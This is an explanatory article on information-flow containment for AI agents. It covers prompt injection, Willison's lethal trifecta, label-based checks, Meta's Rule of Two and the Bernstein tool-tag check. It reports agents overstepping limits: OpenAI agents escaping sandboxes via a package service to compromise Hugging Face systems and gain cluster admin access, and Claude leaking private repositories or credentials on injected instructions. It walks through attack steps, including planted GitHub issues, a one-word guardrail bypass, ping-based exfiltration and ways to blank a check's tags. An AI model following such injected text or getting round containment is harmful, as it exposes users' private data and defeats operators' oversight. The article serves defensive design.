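# Information-flow containment for AI agents that combine private data, untrusted content and external channels

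## How an agent leaks data, and how a system can track what it has read

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the actions and ordinary software carries them out. People connect agents to their mail, files, source code and company databases because an agent can do little for them without that access. Many of these agents also read web pages and messages from strangers, and can send mail or open web addresses. Information-flow containment is a way to keep private data inside such a system. Software outside the model records what the agent has read and checks that record before letting the agent act. The method comes from 1970s work on computers, typically government and military ones, that held files at several levels of secrecy.

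### The agent loop and prompt injection

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's task, standing instructions from the developer and a list of tools, and it produces text. When that text contains a tool call, such as a request to open a file or fetch a web page, the surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the context, which is everything the model reads before it writes again. The model then produces another call or a final answer. A run is one execution from task to finish. A record of a run may include instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory operations and messages from other agents (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent Traces to Trust*).

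Everything an agent reads reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A user's request and a stranger's email are part of the same sequence, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the text it should obey from the text it shouldn't. The programmer Simon Willison traces the whole problem to this in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Models are useful because they follow instructions written in plain language, but they follow them wherever they occur in the context. He had earlier named the resulting attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text where an agent will read it, and the model acts on that text as if it came from the user.

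Processors and databases have ways to keep data from being treated as instructions. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, and a database can take a command and the user's input separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, finds no equivalent for language models. Developers wrap outside text in delimiters and train models to ignore instructions inside them, but persistent attackers have kept getting through. A strict ban on following instructions in outside text would also block too much useful work, because an agent that reads a software manual is supposed to follow its instructions.

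Attacks can also look like ordinary messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It read like a colleague's follow-up on a staff restructuring, and claimed that the assistant had authority to look up an employee's details and submit them for verification. In tests where the user asked for research on the day's email, the attack worked half the time. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

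Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate rose to 5 or 6% when attackers could adapt and had a hundred tries, which someone could get by posting a hundred comments. In September Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model up to then on an external prompt-injection benchmark. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts over 72 scenarios against three other recent Claude models, with an automatic reviewer of actions switched on, and none succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of that result before he would call the problem solved, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's automated attack system consistently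 got past the defences of GPT-5.5. Containment therefore assumes that injections will sometimes work.

### Three conditions for theft

A successful injection can lead to stolen data only if the agent meets three conditions, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: it can access private data, it reads untrusted content (text or images that an attacker could have created), and it has an external channel (a way to send information out). Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. An agent without private data has nothing worth sending, and an attacker can't give instructions to an agent that reads no untrusted content. If the agent has no external channel, it may still follow the attacker's instructions, but it can't send the data out.

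It is hard to be sure that a condition is absent, because external channels can exist in unexpected places. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. Such a message could contain images hosted elsewhere, and when the user opened it, the requests for those images carried data to an attacker. In July 2026 he described a vulnerability that the researcher Ayush Paul had found in Claude's web tool. The tool blocked any address the model had composed itself, so the model could not write private facts into a link, but it allowed links on pages the model had already opened. Paul arranged which links were available and learned a user's name, home city and employer from the ones the model followed. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

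Untrusted content is just as hard to identify. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic had a researcher email an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. The attacker's text came through the user, the one source an agent can hardly treat as hostile.

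Willison considers the external channel the easiest of the three to remove without making the agent useless. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional ChatGPT setting, restricts this channel by limiting browsing to stored copies of pages and disabling agent mode and file downloads, among other things. It does not block the injection itself, so a hostile instruction in an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer. OpenAI also gives no guarantee against leaks through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features. An agent can still take destructive actions wherever it has write access. Anthropic concedes that a compromised Claude could damage everything in the folder its user has opened to it, even if it cannot reach the rest of the machine.

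### Access control and information flow

Most computer systems protect data with access control, which checks each request to see whether the user or program may read that file or use that tool. An agent can leak data even when every one of these decisions is correct. For example, a user may want an agent to be able to read a salary file and send mail. The harm comes from data moving from the file into the mail, which no rule about either action alone describes. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, that granting access only to programs that never leak would close this gap, but access control provides no way to identify those programs.

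Information-flow control follows the data instead. Its standard account comes from the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model has objects that hold information (files, variables, even users), processes that move it, and a set of security classes, with one class attached to each object. A flow relation, written A → B, states that information of class A may go into an object of class B. A combining operator, written ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and puts it into b, then security requires, with each letter standing for the class of its object,

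a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ → b

The operator gives the result the least upper bound of the inputs' classes, which is the lowest class at least as restrictive as every one of them. Denning justifies this with a hypothetical system that allows the statement c := a + b but forbids c := a. Anyone could run the allowed statement with b set to zero and copy the contents of a into c. A result can therefore never have a looser class than any of its inputs. She also showed that under these assumptions a sequence of operations is secure whenever each operation is, which is not true of access control. With labels, a system can check one action at a time, because the label on the data carries the relevant history.

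Denning wrote about secrecy. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with the observation that trustworthiness can have labels too, running the other way: confidentiality labels keep information from reaching the wrong destinations, and integrity labels keep it from arriving from the wrong sources. *Language-Based Agent Control* glosses the pair as two questions about a piece of data, who may observe it and what sources influenced it. Some agent systems track both at once. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across many requests, every value has a confidentiality label c and an integrity label i, and values combine by the rule

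(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

which raises confidentiality and lowers integrity. The system attaches labels at sources, the places where data comes in, and checks them at sinks, the places where data leaves or takes effect.

The smallest case has two values for each label, public or private and trusted or untrusted. Say an agent holds a salary file, labelled (private, trusted), and a web page, labelled (public, untrusted), and runs two lines:

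```
draft = salaries + webpage
send(draft, outside_address)
```

The first line gives the draft the label (private, untrusted). The outside address may receive only public data, so the check blocks the second line. If the draft had come only from the web page, its label would be (public, untrusted) and the confidentiality rule would allow the agent to send it. An operator who also requires trusted data for outgoing mail would still block it. Under plain access control, both lines would run regardless of what the draft contains, as long as the agent may read the file and send mail. Labels can also be finer, as in Denning's example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where a report that draws on medical and financial data may go only to places cleared for both.

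### When a language model does the combining

In the two-line program, it is easy to see what went into the draft, but Denning had already dealt with less obvious cases. The statement "if a = 0 then b := 0" copies nothing from a to b, yet someone who knows that b was nonzero beforehand can learn from its final value whether a was zero. She called this an implicit flow. Paul's attack on Claude's web tool is similar, because the model never wrote the private facts into an address, but the links it chose depended on them.

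For conventional programs, an analyser can examine every branch of the code in advance and work out which variables a secret could affect. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that this gives more exact results than watching a single execution. A language model has no such code to analyse. Any word it produces may depend on any part of its context, so nobody can tell from the line "the meeting is at three" alone whether it is an honest summary of a calendar or a signal about a figure in the salary file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that for now one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

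In its simplest form, this means giving the whole context one label, called a context label, which becomes more restrictive with each sensitive or untrusted item the model reads and does not relax during the run. Denning had already allowed a process to take its class from the history of classes it had had access to. The assumption is safe but limits what the agent can do. After one private file, everything the model writes counts as private, including the time of the meeting. The spread of such labels until they block harmless work is called label creep. A system can keep the context label less restrictive by keeping content away from the main model. For example, a quarantined model, which is a second model without tools, can read untrusted text in its place.

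The other solution would be to measure what an output depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sketches several ways to do this, including estimating how much information about each input an output carries, removing or altering an input to see whether the agent's actions change, and examining the model's internals. It lists these as open problems, so a containment layer cannot rely on them yet. A more modest option is to choose how finely to label the context, for example by message or by the web address each piece of text came from.

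### Where a check can sit

An operator can place a check at several points around the agent's loop, and the information available to the check differs at each one. Before a run starts, software can inspect which tools and data the agent will receive and refuse a dangerous combination. This needs no tracking, but it judges the run by what might happen. A check between the tool and the model can withhold a result before the agent reads it, so the context label doesn't change. A check at a tool call can use both the record of the run and the exact action proposed. OpenAI's Safe Url works at this point. It is designed to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party, and then either shows the user what would leave or blocks the transfer. Finally, a proxy at the network edge can check outgoing connections, including those from code the agent wrote. The proxy has access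 to the destination and perhaps the contents, but usually not to a record of what the model had read beforehand.

A system can combine these positions. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for general office work), tool calls pass through proxies that enforce rules on file and network access and can inspect what the tools return before the model reads it.

A check offers little protection, wherever it sits, if an agent can get around it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents were running internal evaluations with some safeguards off. Their sandboxes restricted direct internet connections but shared a service for downloading software packages, which could make outgoing requests on the agents' behalf. The agents used this service to reach the internet, compromise systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gain administrator access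 to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No outside attacker was involved. The record of what an agent has read also needs protection, because an agent that can edit its own labels can clear itself to send anything. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records among the systems they surveyed.

### Narrowing a rule and removing a check

A rule strict enough to be safe will eventually block something the user needs. The operator can then remove the check for one tool, user or run. Lockdown Mode lets a user do this by turning the protection off for a single chat. Alternatively, the operator can narrow the rule by making its condition more exact, while still running the check on every action the rule covers. For example, a rule that forbids all outgoing mail once a run has read private data could be narrowed to forbid only mail to addresses outside the company. The software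 would still check every outgoing message after the run had read private data, but it would let mail to colleagues through.

Declassification and endorsement are long-standing terms in information-flow research for authorised exceptions. Declassification means deliberately releasing private data to people its label excludes, and endorsement means deliberately treating untrusted content as trusted for some purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires that a policy authorise any such exception and that enforcement continue while the agent runs.

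Asking a person to approve each exception is close to having no check, because people rarely refuse. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In a controlled study that Willison cites, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command inserted partway through a session.

An exemption can also be broader than it looks. Claude Code once required approval for many shell commands that could send data out, but not for ping, which tests whether another machine answers. An injected instruction made the agent read secret keys and send them to an attacker through the address lookup that ping performs. The exemption allowed ping with any arguments, so its calls went unchecked. A narrower exemption would have let ping reach only a fixed list of machines, with every call checked against that list.

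## Two leaks of private GitHub repositories through public issues

Developers use GitHub to store source code and work on it together. Each project has a repository, which is either public, so anyone can read it, or private, so only people with permission can. Anyone on GitHub can normally post an issue on a public repository to report a bug or ask for a change. Some developers now have agents read these issues and act on them. In May 2025, and again in July 2026, researchers showed that text in a public issue could make an agent copy private material onto a public page. Both times, the agents used access that their operators had given them, and the researchers didn't steal a password or break into a server.

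### The tool-server leak of May 2025

An agent can connect to GitHub through a tool server, a program that lets it perform operations such as listing issues, reading files and proposing changes. GitHub's own server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that this server works on the user's account, so an agent can reach private information through it.

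Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows what a hostile issue could do with that access. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, researchers at this Zurich security firm, used a demonstration account with a public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones with personal projects and information about the account's owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus. The leak then took four steps:

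1. In the role of an attacker, the researchers opened an issue on the game's repository that contained instructions for any agent reading it.
2. In the role of the owner, they asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues.
3. Claude went through the list, reached the planted issue and followed it, which brought data from the private repositories into its context.
4. Claude opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to a repository, and put the private data in it. Anyone could read the pull request because the game's repository was public.

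The pull request gave away information about the private repositories, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Every step was within the agent's permissions. The owner was allowed to read the issues, read the private repositories and propose changes to the game, so an agent working on the owner's account could do the same. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that developers could avoid the leak by checking each action, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow" instead.

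Willison had worried that people would accidentally assemble the lethal trifecta by connecting several tool servers that each supplied one part. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he pointed out that GitHub's server supplied all three parts by itself. He could recommend only great care.

Any agent that used the server was open to the same attack, whatever its model. Invariant Labs did not blame the server's code and thought GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. One remedy was a credential limited to the repositories the agent needs, but the firm thought such credentials were often too rigid. It proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own product, Guardrails, could enforce. Guardrails compares each repository action with the earlier ones in the session and blocks it if the repository's name or owner is different. Under this rule, Claude could still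 have read the hostile issue in the demonstration, but its first attempt to open a private repository would have been blocked.

This rule needs very little tracking, because the software only has to record which repository the run began with. However, it would also block harmless actions, such as copying a fix between two public repositories. It covers only the tools on the operator's list, so an agent could still read a private file through some other tool and publish it. An operator could narrow the rule to block only writes to a public repository after the run has read a private one. The software would then need to identify which repositories are private, and it would still have to check every write.

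GitHub added a different check to the server in August 2025. According to GitHub (2025), it scans tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, which an injected instruction might make an agent paste into a call. This would have been little help against the leak in May, because a scanner that searches for credentials would not flag a salary or a plan to move abroad.

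### GitLost

In the 2025 demonstration, the account owner started the run and could have watched it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026, doesn't need anyone present. It builds on GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs in response to events in a repository. Microsoft (2026) describes Actions as designed for deterministic automation, such as running tests. With Agentic Workflows, a developer writes instructions in plain English, and an event such as a new issue starts an agent that carries them out. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), no human gives approval before the agent acts.

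Noma Security, a company that sells access control, testing and monitoring for AI agents, published the GitLost attack on such a workflow on 6 July 2026. *GitLost*, by the company's research lead, Levi, describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a public comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

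The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and wrote it to look like a routine message from a sales executive after a customer meeting. Among ordinary items, it included a request for a file from a private repository. After the issue was assigned, the agent fetched the README, a project's introductory file, from a public and a private repository and posted both in a comment that anyone could read. The private README was only a short description of a test project, but the agent could have published anything else its credentials covered.

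Accounts differ on who assigned the issue. Levi writes that a GitHub automation did, whereas MCP Directory's *GitLost*, which examined the published workflow files, says the researchers did it themselves. An outside attacker would have had to wait for the organisation's staff or software to assign it. Levi says the attack also worked with other triggers, so the assignment may not have been much of an obstacle.

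The workflow had some safeguards. MCP Directory found that the agent's GitHub credential was read-only. The agent could not post anything itself, so it handed proposed comments to a separate job, which could post only comments under this workflow's settings. GitHub had also put the agent behind a network firewall and added an automatic scan of proposed outputs for signs of an attack. These measures kept the agent from changing the private repository, but a leak requires only permission to read in one place and write in another. The separate job checked that the agent was proposing a comment, but as MCP Directory reads the configuration, nothing checked whether the comment contained text from another repository.

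One safeguard blocked the researchers until they tried variations of the request and found that adding a single common word made the agent comply. It isn't clear which safeguard this defeated. Levi refers to GitHub's guardrails and says that the model reframed its output rather than refusing. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that guardrails built into GitHub's Copilot had refused the request on its own, although the workflow file names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. MCP Directory thinks the word got past the output scan. In all three accounts, the safeguard depended on how the request was phrased, so an attacker who can keep opening issues can try new phrasings until one works.

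### The three conditions in both cases

| | Tool server, May 2025 | GitLost, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | An issue on a public repository, which anyone on GitHub could write | An issue on a public repository, which anyone on GitHub could write |
| Private data | Private repositories that the user's account could read | Private repositories that the workflow's credential could read |
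| External channel | A pull request on the public repository | A comment on the public issue |
| Start of the run | The owner asked about open issues | Someone or something assigned the issue |
| Human approval | A prompt before each call, which the user could turn off | None |

In both cases the software checked separately whether the agent could read a private repository and whether it could write on a public page, but had no rule connecting the two. A context label would have connected them, and Microsoft has since applied such labels to the 2025 leak.

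The two cases differ in whom the agent was working for. A Hacker News commenter quoted by MCP Directory argued that an agent answering issues is really serving the issue's author, and should have no permission that the author lacks. That rule would have prevented GitLost, because a stranger has no right to read the private repository. It would not have prevented the 2025 leak, because the request came from the owner, who was entitled to see everything Claude read. The harm arose only when Claude put that information where others could see it.

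### A flaw in the product or too much access

Noma presented GitLost as a critical vulnerability, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reported it as one. Several developers objected on the page where Noma had published its demonstration. According to MCP Directory, they argued that the researchers had created an access token, given it access to private repositories and supplied it to an agent that answers strangers. GitHub could hardly prevent that, and its documentation already told users to grant access to as few repositories as possible. On Hacker News, another critic compared the setup to giving an ordinary automated job access to secrets and running it on code that strangers submit.

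The documentation supports them on the facts. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent's GitHub tools can by default read the current repository and public ones, and an operator must add a credential to let them read other private repositories. GitHub also documents a setting that confines the tools to the current repository. The permissions declared in Noma's workflow covered only its own repository, so the wider access must have come from an added credential. A workflow with the default access would not have leaked the file.

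Levi traces the leak to prompt injection. In comments to SC Media for *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, he said the danger arises when an organisation gives an agent access to many repositories so that it has enough context, but the same agent takes its input from a public one. He added that Noma's advice relies more on isolation, review and limited credentials than on filtering. MCP Directory accepts the developers' point about the token but thinks it proves little, because any demonstration has to create the conditions it is meant to test. It thinks the more important question is how many organisations have connected a similar token to an agent that reads public issues. It suspects that some have, since one credential for everything is more convenient than one per repository.

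The demonstration therefore shows that an operator who adds a broad credential to Agentic Workflows cannot count on the product's other safeguards to contain the result. It doesn't show that the product leaks private code as GitHub supplies it. Expert Insights similarly blames an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that the researchers could bypass through their choice of words. The operator made the decisive mistake, but it is an easy one to make, and a check on data moving from private to public repositories would have caught the resulting leak.

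GitHub said little in public. Noma had told the company about the problem before publishing, and SiliconANGLE reports that it published with GitHub's knowledge. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* says Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had not yet added. GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register. Kiteworks's *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation, but that Noma considered the design flaw still present. Kiteworks also sells security products, and its newsletter doesn't describe the new text.

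Within a week of the disclosure, the open-source project's developers were working on a setting to exempt a workflow from limits on flows from private to public repositories. GitHub also offers a filter that sets how trustworthy content must be before a workflow agent may read it. GitHub Agentic Workflows left preview on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*) and is now open to every repository on the site. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes read-only defaults and separate jobs for writing, but notes that these protections do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, so a workflow's safety still depends on how its operator configures it.

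### Evidence of real thefts

Both leaks were demonstrations on repositories set up for the purpose, and there is no documented case of an attacker using either route. The clearest statement about GitLost is from Cross (2026), who wrote in September in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that nobody had reported exploitation outside the demonstration. This is modest evidence that none occurred, since a victim may not notice a leak or may choose not to disclose it.

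The underlying weakness is common in real projects. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 13,392 agentic workflows from 10,792 repositories for places where text from issues, comments or pull requests could steer an agent. An automated tool flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable under the study's assumptions, or about one for every 27 workflows. The count includes every kind of harm an attacker might cause through an agent, so readers can't tell from it how many of these workflows could also read private repositories.

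But agents have published private material on GitHub outside demonstrations. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that coding agents posted internal images, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations.

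## Meta's Rule of Two and Bernstein's check before a run starts

Both GitHub agents met all three conditions for theft as soon as they started, so the danger was predictable from their tools and permissions alone. Meta has published a design rule meant to keep agents out of this position. Bernstein, an open-source program that runs coding agents, enforces a similar rule by refusing to start an agent that meets all three conditions.

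### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties, and says an agent should have no more than two of them within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context, the agent must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable method of validating them. Meta means the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, which was a distant prospect in late 2025. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, discussed the rule alongside *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper that tested twelve published defences. The developers of most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attackers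 who adapted their attempts beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

Property C is broader than Willison's external channel because it also includes changing state, which means altering files, records or systems. The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who injects an instruction to delete a company's files needs no external channel, because no data has to leave the company. Under Meta's rule, an agent that reads strangers' text and can delete important files has all three properties. Willison welcomed the addition because some of the worst things an injection can do involve no theft.

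Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, looks things up in the inbox and sends replies. A spam message instructs it to gather private mail and forward it to the attacker. The developer can prevent this in three ways:

- Without A, the bot processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters its context.
- Without B, the bot has no sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment. It may obey the spam, but it has nothing worth forwarding.
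- Without C, the bot sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

Dropping C limits a mail assistant the least, since a bot without access to a real inbox is useless and one that ignores mail from strangers misses much of what arrives. Meta does not require a developer to remove a property completely. The bot can still send mail, but Meta counts it as lacking C because the recipients are limited.

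Meta treats a travel assistant similarly. The assistant may search the web only at addresses that trusted sources have returned, and a person confirms each booking. The sources need to be trusted, since Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's web tool relied on links that he had arranged.

An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, it first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it gains that access. An attacker's text may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

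### Harm with only two properties

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do damage without any private data, and that an exception for this pair would complicate the rule. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. Under that definition, an agent without B could change only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk".

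Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but operators have to interpret B very broadly. For example, an agent might read customers' messages and update a company's public price list. By Ayzenberg's definition the price list is a sensitive system, because letting a stranger rewrite it would harm the company. But since the agent handles no private data, an operator might conclude that it lacks B and let it run unsupervised.

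Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary precautions such as limiting privileges. It doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against milder effects of injection such as false information in an answer. Supervision can also fail if the user confirms a warning without thinking, as many Claude Code users seem to do.

Some useful agents don't fit the rule well. *Escaping the Trifecta* (Duffield, 2026) describes a cloud agent that starts whenever someone escalates a bug ticket and usually responds with a pull request. It would struggle to diagnose a live fault without production data, or a fault involving an outside system without searching the web. Meta acknowledges human approval is disruptive or ineffective for background processes, and hopes other AI systems will eventually be able to supervise them.

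### How Bernstein combines the tags

Meta suggested that tools could declare which properties they involve, so that software could apply the rule. Bernstein works in much this way but uses Willison's three conditions instead of Meta's. It divides a programming goal into tasks, runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex on them in parallel, and merges the work that passes its tests. It is a small project with a single maintainer and reported 419 GitHub stars in May 2026.

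Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model* gives every known tool a set of tags: private data, untrusted input and external communication. Before an agent starts, ordinary Python code forms the union of the tags on its configured tools. If C(t) is the set of tags on tool t, Bernstein refuses to start the agent when

C(t₁) ∪ C(t₂) ∪ … ∪ C(tₙ) = {private data, untrusted input, external communication}

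The union of tags resembles Denning's combining operator, but it combines what tools can do rather than the classes of actual data. Including another tool can only add tags, so it can never make a forbidden combination acceptable. A tool with no declared tags counts as having all three, so the check refuses any run that includes one.

Bernstein's default tags give these results:

| Configured tools | Private data | Untrusted input | External communication | Result |
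|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files, search the web | Read files | Search the web | Search the web | Refused |
| Read files, post a comment | Read files | None | Post a comment | Allowed |
| Read a repository, fetch an issue | Read a repository | Fetch an issue | Fetch an issue | Refused |
| Fetch an issue, post a comment | None | Fetch an issue | Both | Allowed |

Bernstein blocks an agent from both reading a repository and fetching an issue, even though the agent has no tool for posting anything, because fetching an issue requires a web request to GitHub. Bernstein's *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check* defines external communication as any ability to send data outside the local sandbox, including through a web request.

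With these tags, Bernstein would have refused both GitHub agents from the previous section. An injected instruction can't influence that decision, because the model hasn't read anything yet. According to the project, Bernstein also checks the combination at each tool call, using the same tags.

### What a run could do and what it does

Because the check happens before a run starts, it can only judge the run by the agent's tools, not by how the agent uses them. In Bernstein's table of general tools, all five that bring in untrusted input also carry the external tag. Bernstein therefore refuses any run that combines one of these with a tool that reads private data. To get such a run approved, an operator has to remove the agent's access to either private data or outside text. Removing the tools for posting comments and pushing code is not enough, although Willison considers the external channel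 the easiest condition to remove.

The tags also ignore arguments, the details a tool receives with each call, so reading a repository counts as access to private data even when the repository is public. An agent that answers questions about open-source code and has no secrets to leak gets the same refusal as one that reads a company's private code. Bernstein acknowledges this limit, noting that the check can't distinguish a comment on a public issue from one on a private issue.

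The order of steps makes no difference to Bernstein's check either. An agent might search the web for documentation and then open private files with no further network access. Meta's rule permits this if the agent really can no longer communicate, but Bernstein refuses the combination at the start. Gates that act during a run, such as Omnigent and Open Edison, can let the agent begin and block a later outgoing step.

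An operator could split such a task into two runs, but this can defeat the purpose of the check. Suppose one agent searches the web and saves its notes, and another reads the notes along with private files and posts a comment. Bernstein allows both sets of tools because the check, as documented, combines tags only within one run. But if a hostile instruction from a web page ended up in the notes, the attacker's text would reach an agent that has private data and an external channel.

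The default tags also leave gaps within a single run. Bernstein counts the README of a downloaded software package as untrusted input, but its file-reading tool carries only the private tag. An agent that may read files and post comments could therefore follow an instruction in such a README and publish a private file. The shell command tool also lacks the untrusted tag, although a shell command can download a web page. The union covers only tools, so it misses untrusted text in the task itself, which Bernstein can import as a ticket from services such as GitHub Issues.

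The tags follow Willison's conditions, so they also leave out the kind of damage that Meta extended its rule to cover. In Bernstein's table, deleting a file has no tags. An agent that can search the web and delete files therefore passes the check, even though a hostile page could contain instructions to delete the user's work.

People assign the tags by hand, and their judgements can differ. Bernstein's default table gives posting a GitHub comment only the external tag, but the sample output in Bernstein's description of the matrix also tags a comment tool as private. The default version passes the check when combined with web search, and the sample version does not.

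Bernstein also tags its adapters, the components that connect it to particular coding agents. Of the 19 it lists, 16 carry all three tags, including those for Claude Code and Codex. These tags are justified, because such an agent can read the repository, open web addresses and use GitHub unless someone restricts it. But if an adapter's tags counted towards the union, Bernstein would refuse these agents whatever tools the operator chose. The sample refusal lists only individual tools, which suggests that the adapter's tags may not count in practice. If so, the check depends on the operator's tool list accurately showing what the agent can reach.

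### The operator's choices

If Bernstein refuses a run, the operator can give the agent fewer tools without changing the rule. For example, an agent that answers public issues could lose access to the repository but still post comments. It could no longer quote the code, but it would have no private files to leak. Bernstein's recommended methods are restricting adapters with a list of permitted tools or limiting the credentials each agent receives.

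The operator can also declare more exact tags for a tool, which narrows the rule while the check still runs. This helps most with custom tools, because an undeclared one gets all three tags. Bernstein shows how to declare a tool that posts to the chat service Slack:

```
tools:
  - name: my_plugin.post_to_slack
    capabilities: [external_comm]
```

An agent with this tool can then read private files, as long as none of its tools brings in untrusted input.

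More exact tags could also help with the repository and the issue. An operator could write a tool that fetches issues from one GitHub repository and can't contact any other address. Its requests would go only to GitHub, where an attacker normally couldn't see them, so the tool could reasonably be given only the untrusted tag. Bernstein would then let an agent use it while reading private code. If the operator added a tool for posting comments, the union would again contain all three tags and Bernstein would refuse to start the run. The narrower rule would still have stopped both GitHub leaks.

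The accuracy of a declaration depends on how well the operator knows the tool. Bernstein's own example for fetching tickets from Jira, a work-tracking system, has the untrusted and external tags but not the private one, even though many companies keep confidential information in their tickets. With these tags, an agent could read tickets and post to Slack, and a hostile ticket might get it to post information from a confidential one.

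A single setting controls what happens when the union contains all three tags. In "enforce" mode, the default, Bernstein does not start the agent. In "warn" mode it starts the agent and records a warning, and in "off" mode it starts the agent without a warning. Bernstein recommends warn mode for trying out a plan with unfamiliar tools and enforce mode for production. Both warn and off modes remove the protection, although Bernstein still evaluates every run and saves the result. An operator can search these records for runs that had all three tags, but a leak may already have happened by then.

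None of the three modes matches Meta's supervision option. An operator could come close by choosing warn mode and adding a separate permission rule. According to Bernstein's *Security Hardening Guide*, such rules can require a person's approval for particular tools, file paths or commands, and a rule marked as critical applies in every permission mode. If a rule covered all outgoing tools, a person would have to approve each use of a declared external channel, but the safeguard would depend on that person reading what they approve.

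### Whether anyone can bypass the check

Bernstein calls the refusal "bypass-immune" because it still applies in bypass, a permission mode that relaxes many rules for unattended runs. A plugin also can't override the refusal with a rule that allows the action. This helps protect against someone who loosens permissions for convenience and forgets what else depends on them.

The immunity does not extend to the check's own settings. If the operator selects "off", Bernstein finds the forbidden combination and starts the agent anyway. Changing the tags has a similar effect and is harder to notice. According to Bernstein, declarations in the project's working directory take precedence over the defaults, and an explicitly empty set of tags is valid. If an operator declares web search with no tags, the combined tags for an agent that reads files and searches the web shrink to private data alone.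 The check then no longer covers web search, even though the setting still reads "enforce".

Bernstein's documentation considers a plugin that strips the tags from a tool for reading secrets, but its answer is unconvincing. It says the software rejects such a change if it has loaded a competing declaration, which conflicts with the statement that local declarations take precedence. It then relies on the refusal's immunity, which can't help because there is no refusal once the tags are gone.

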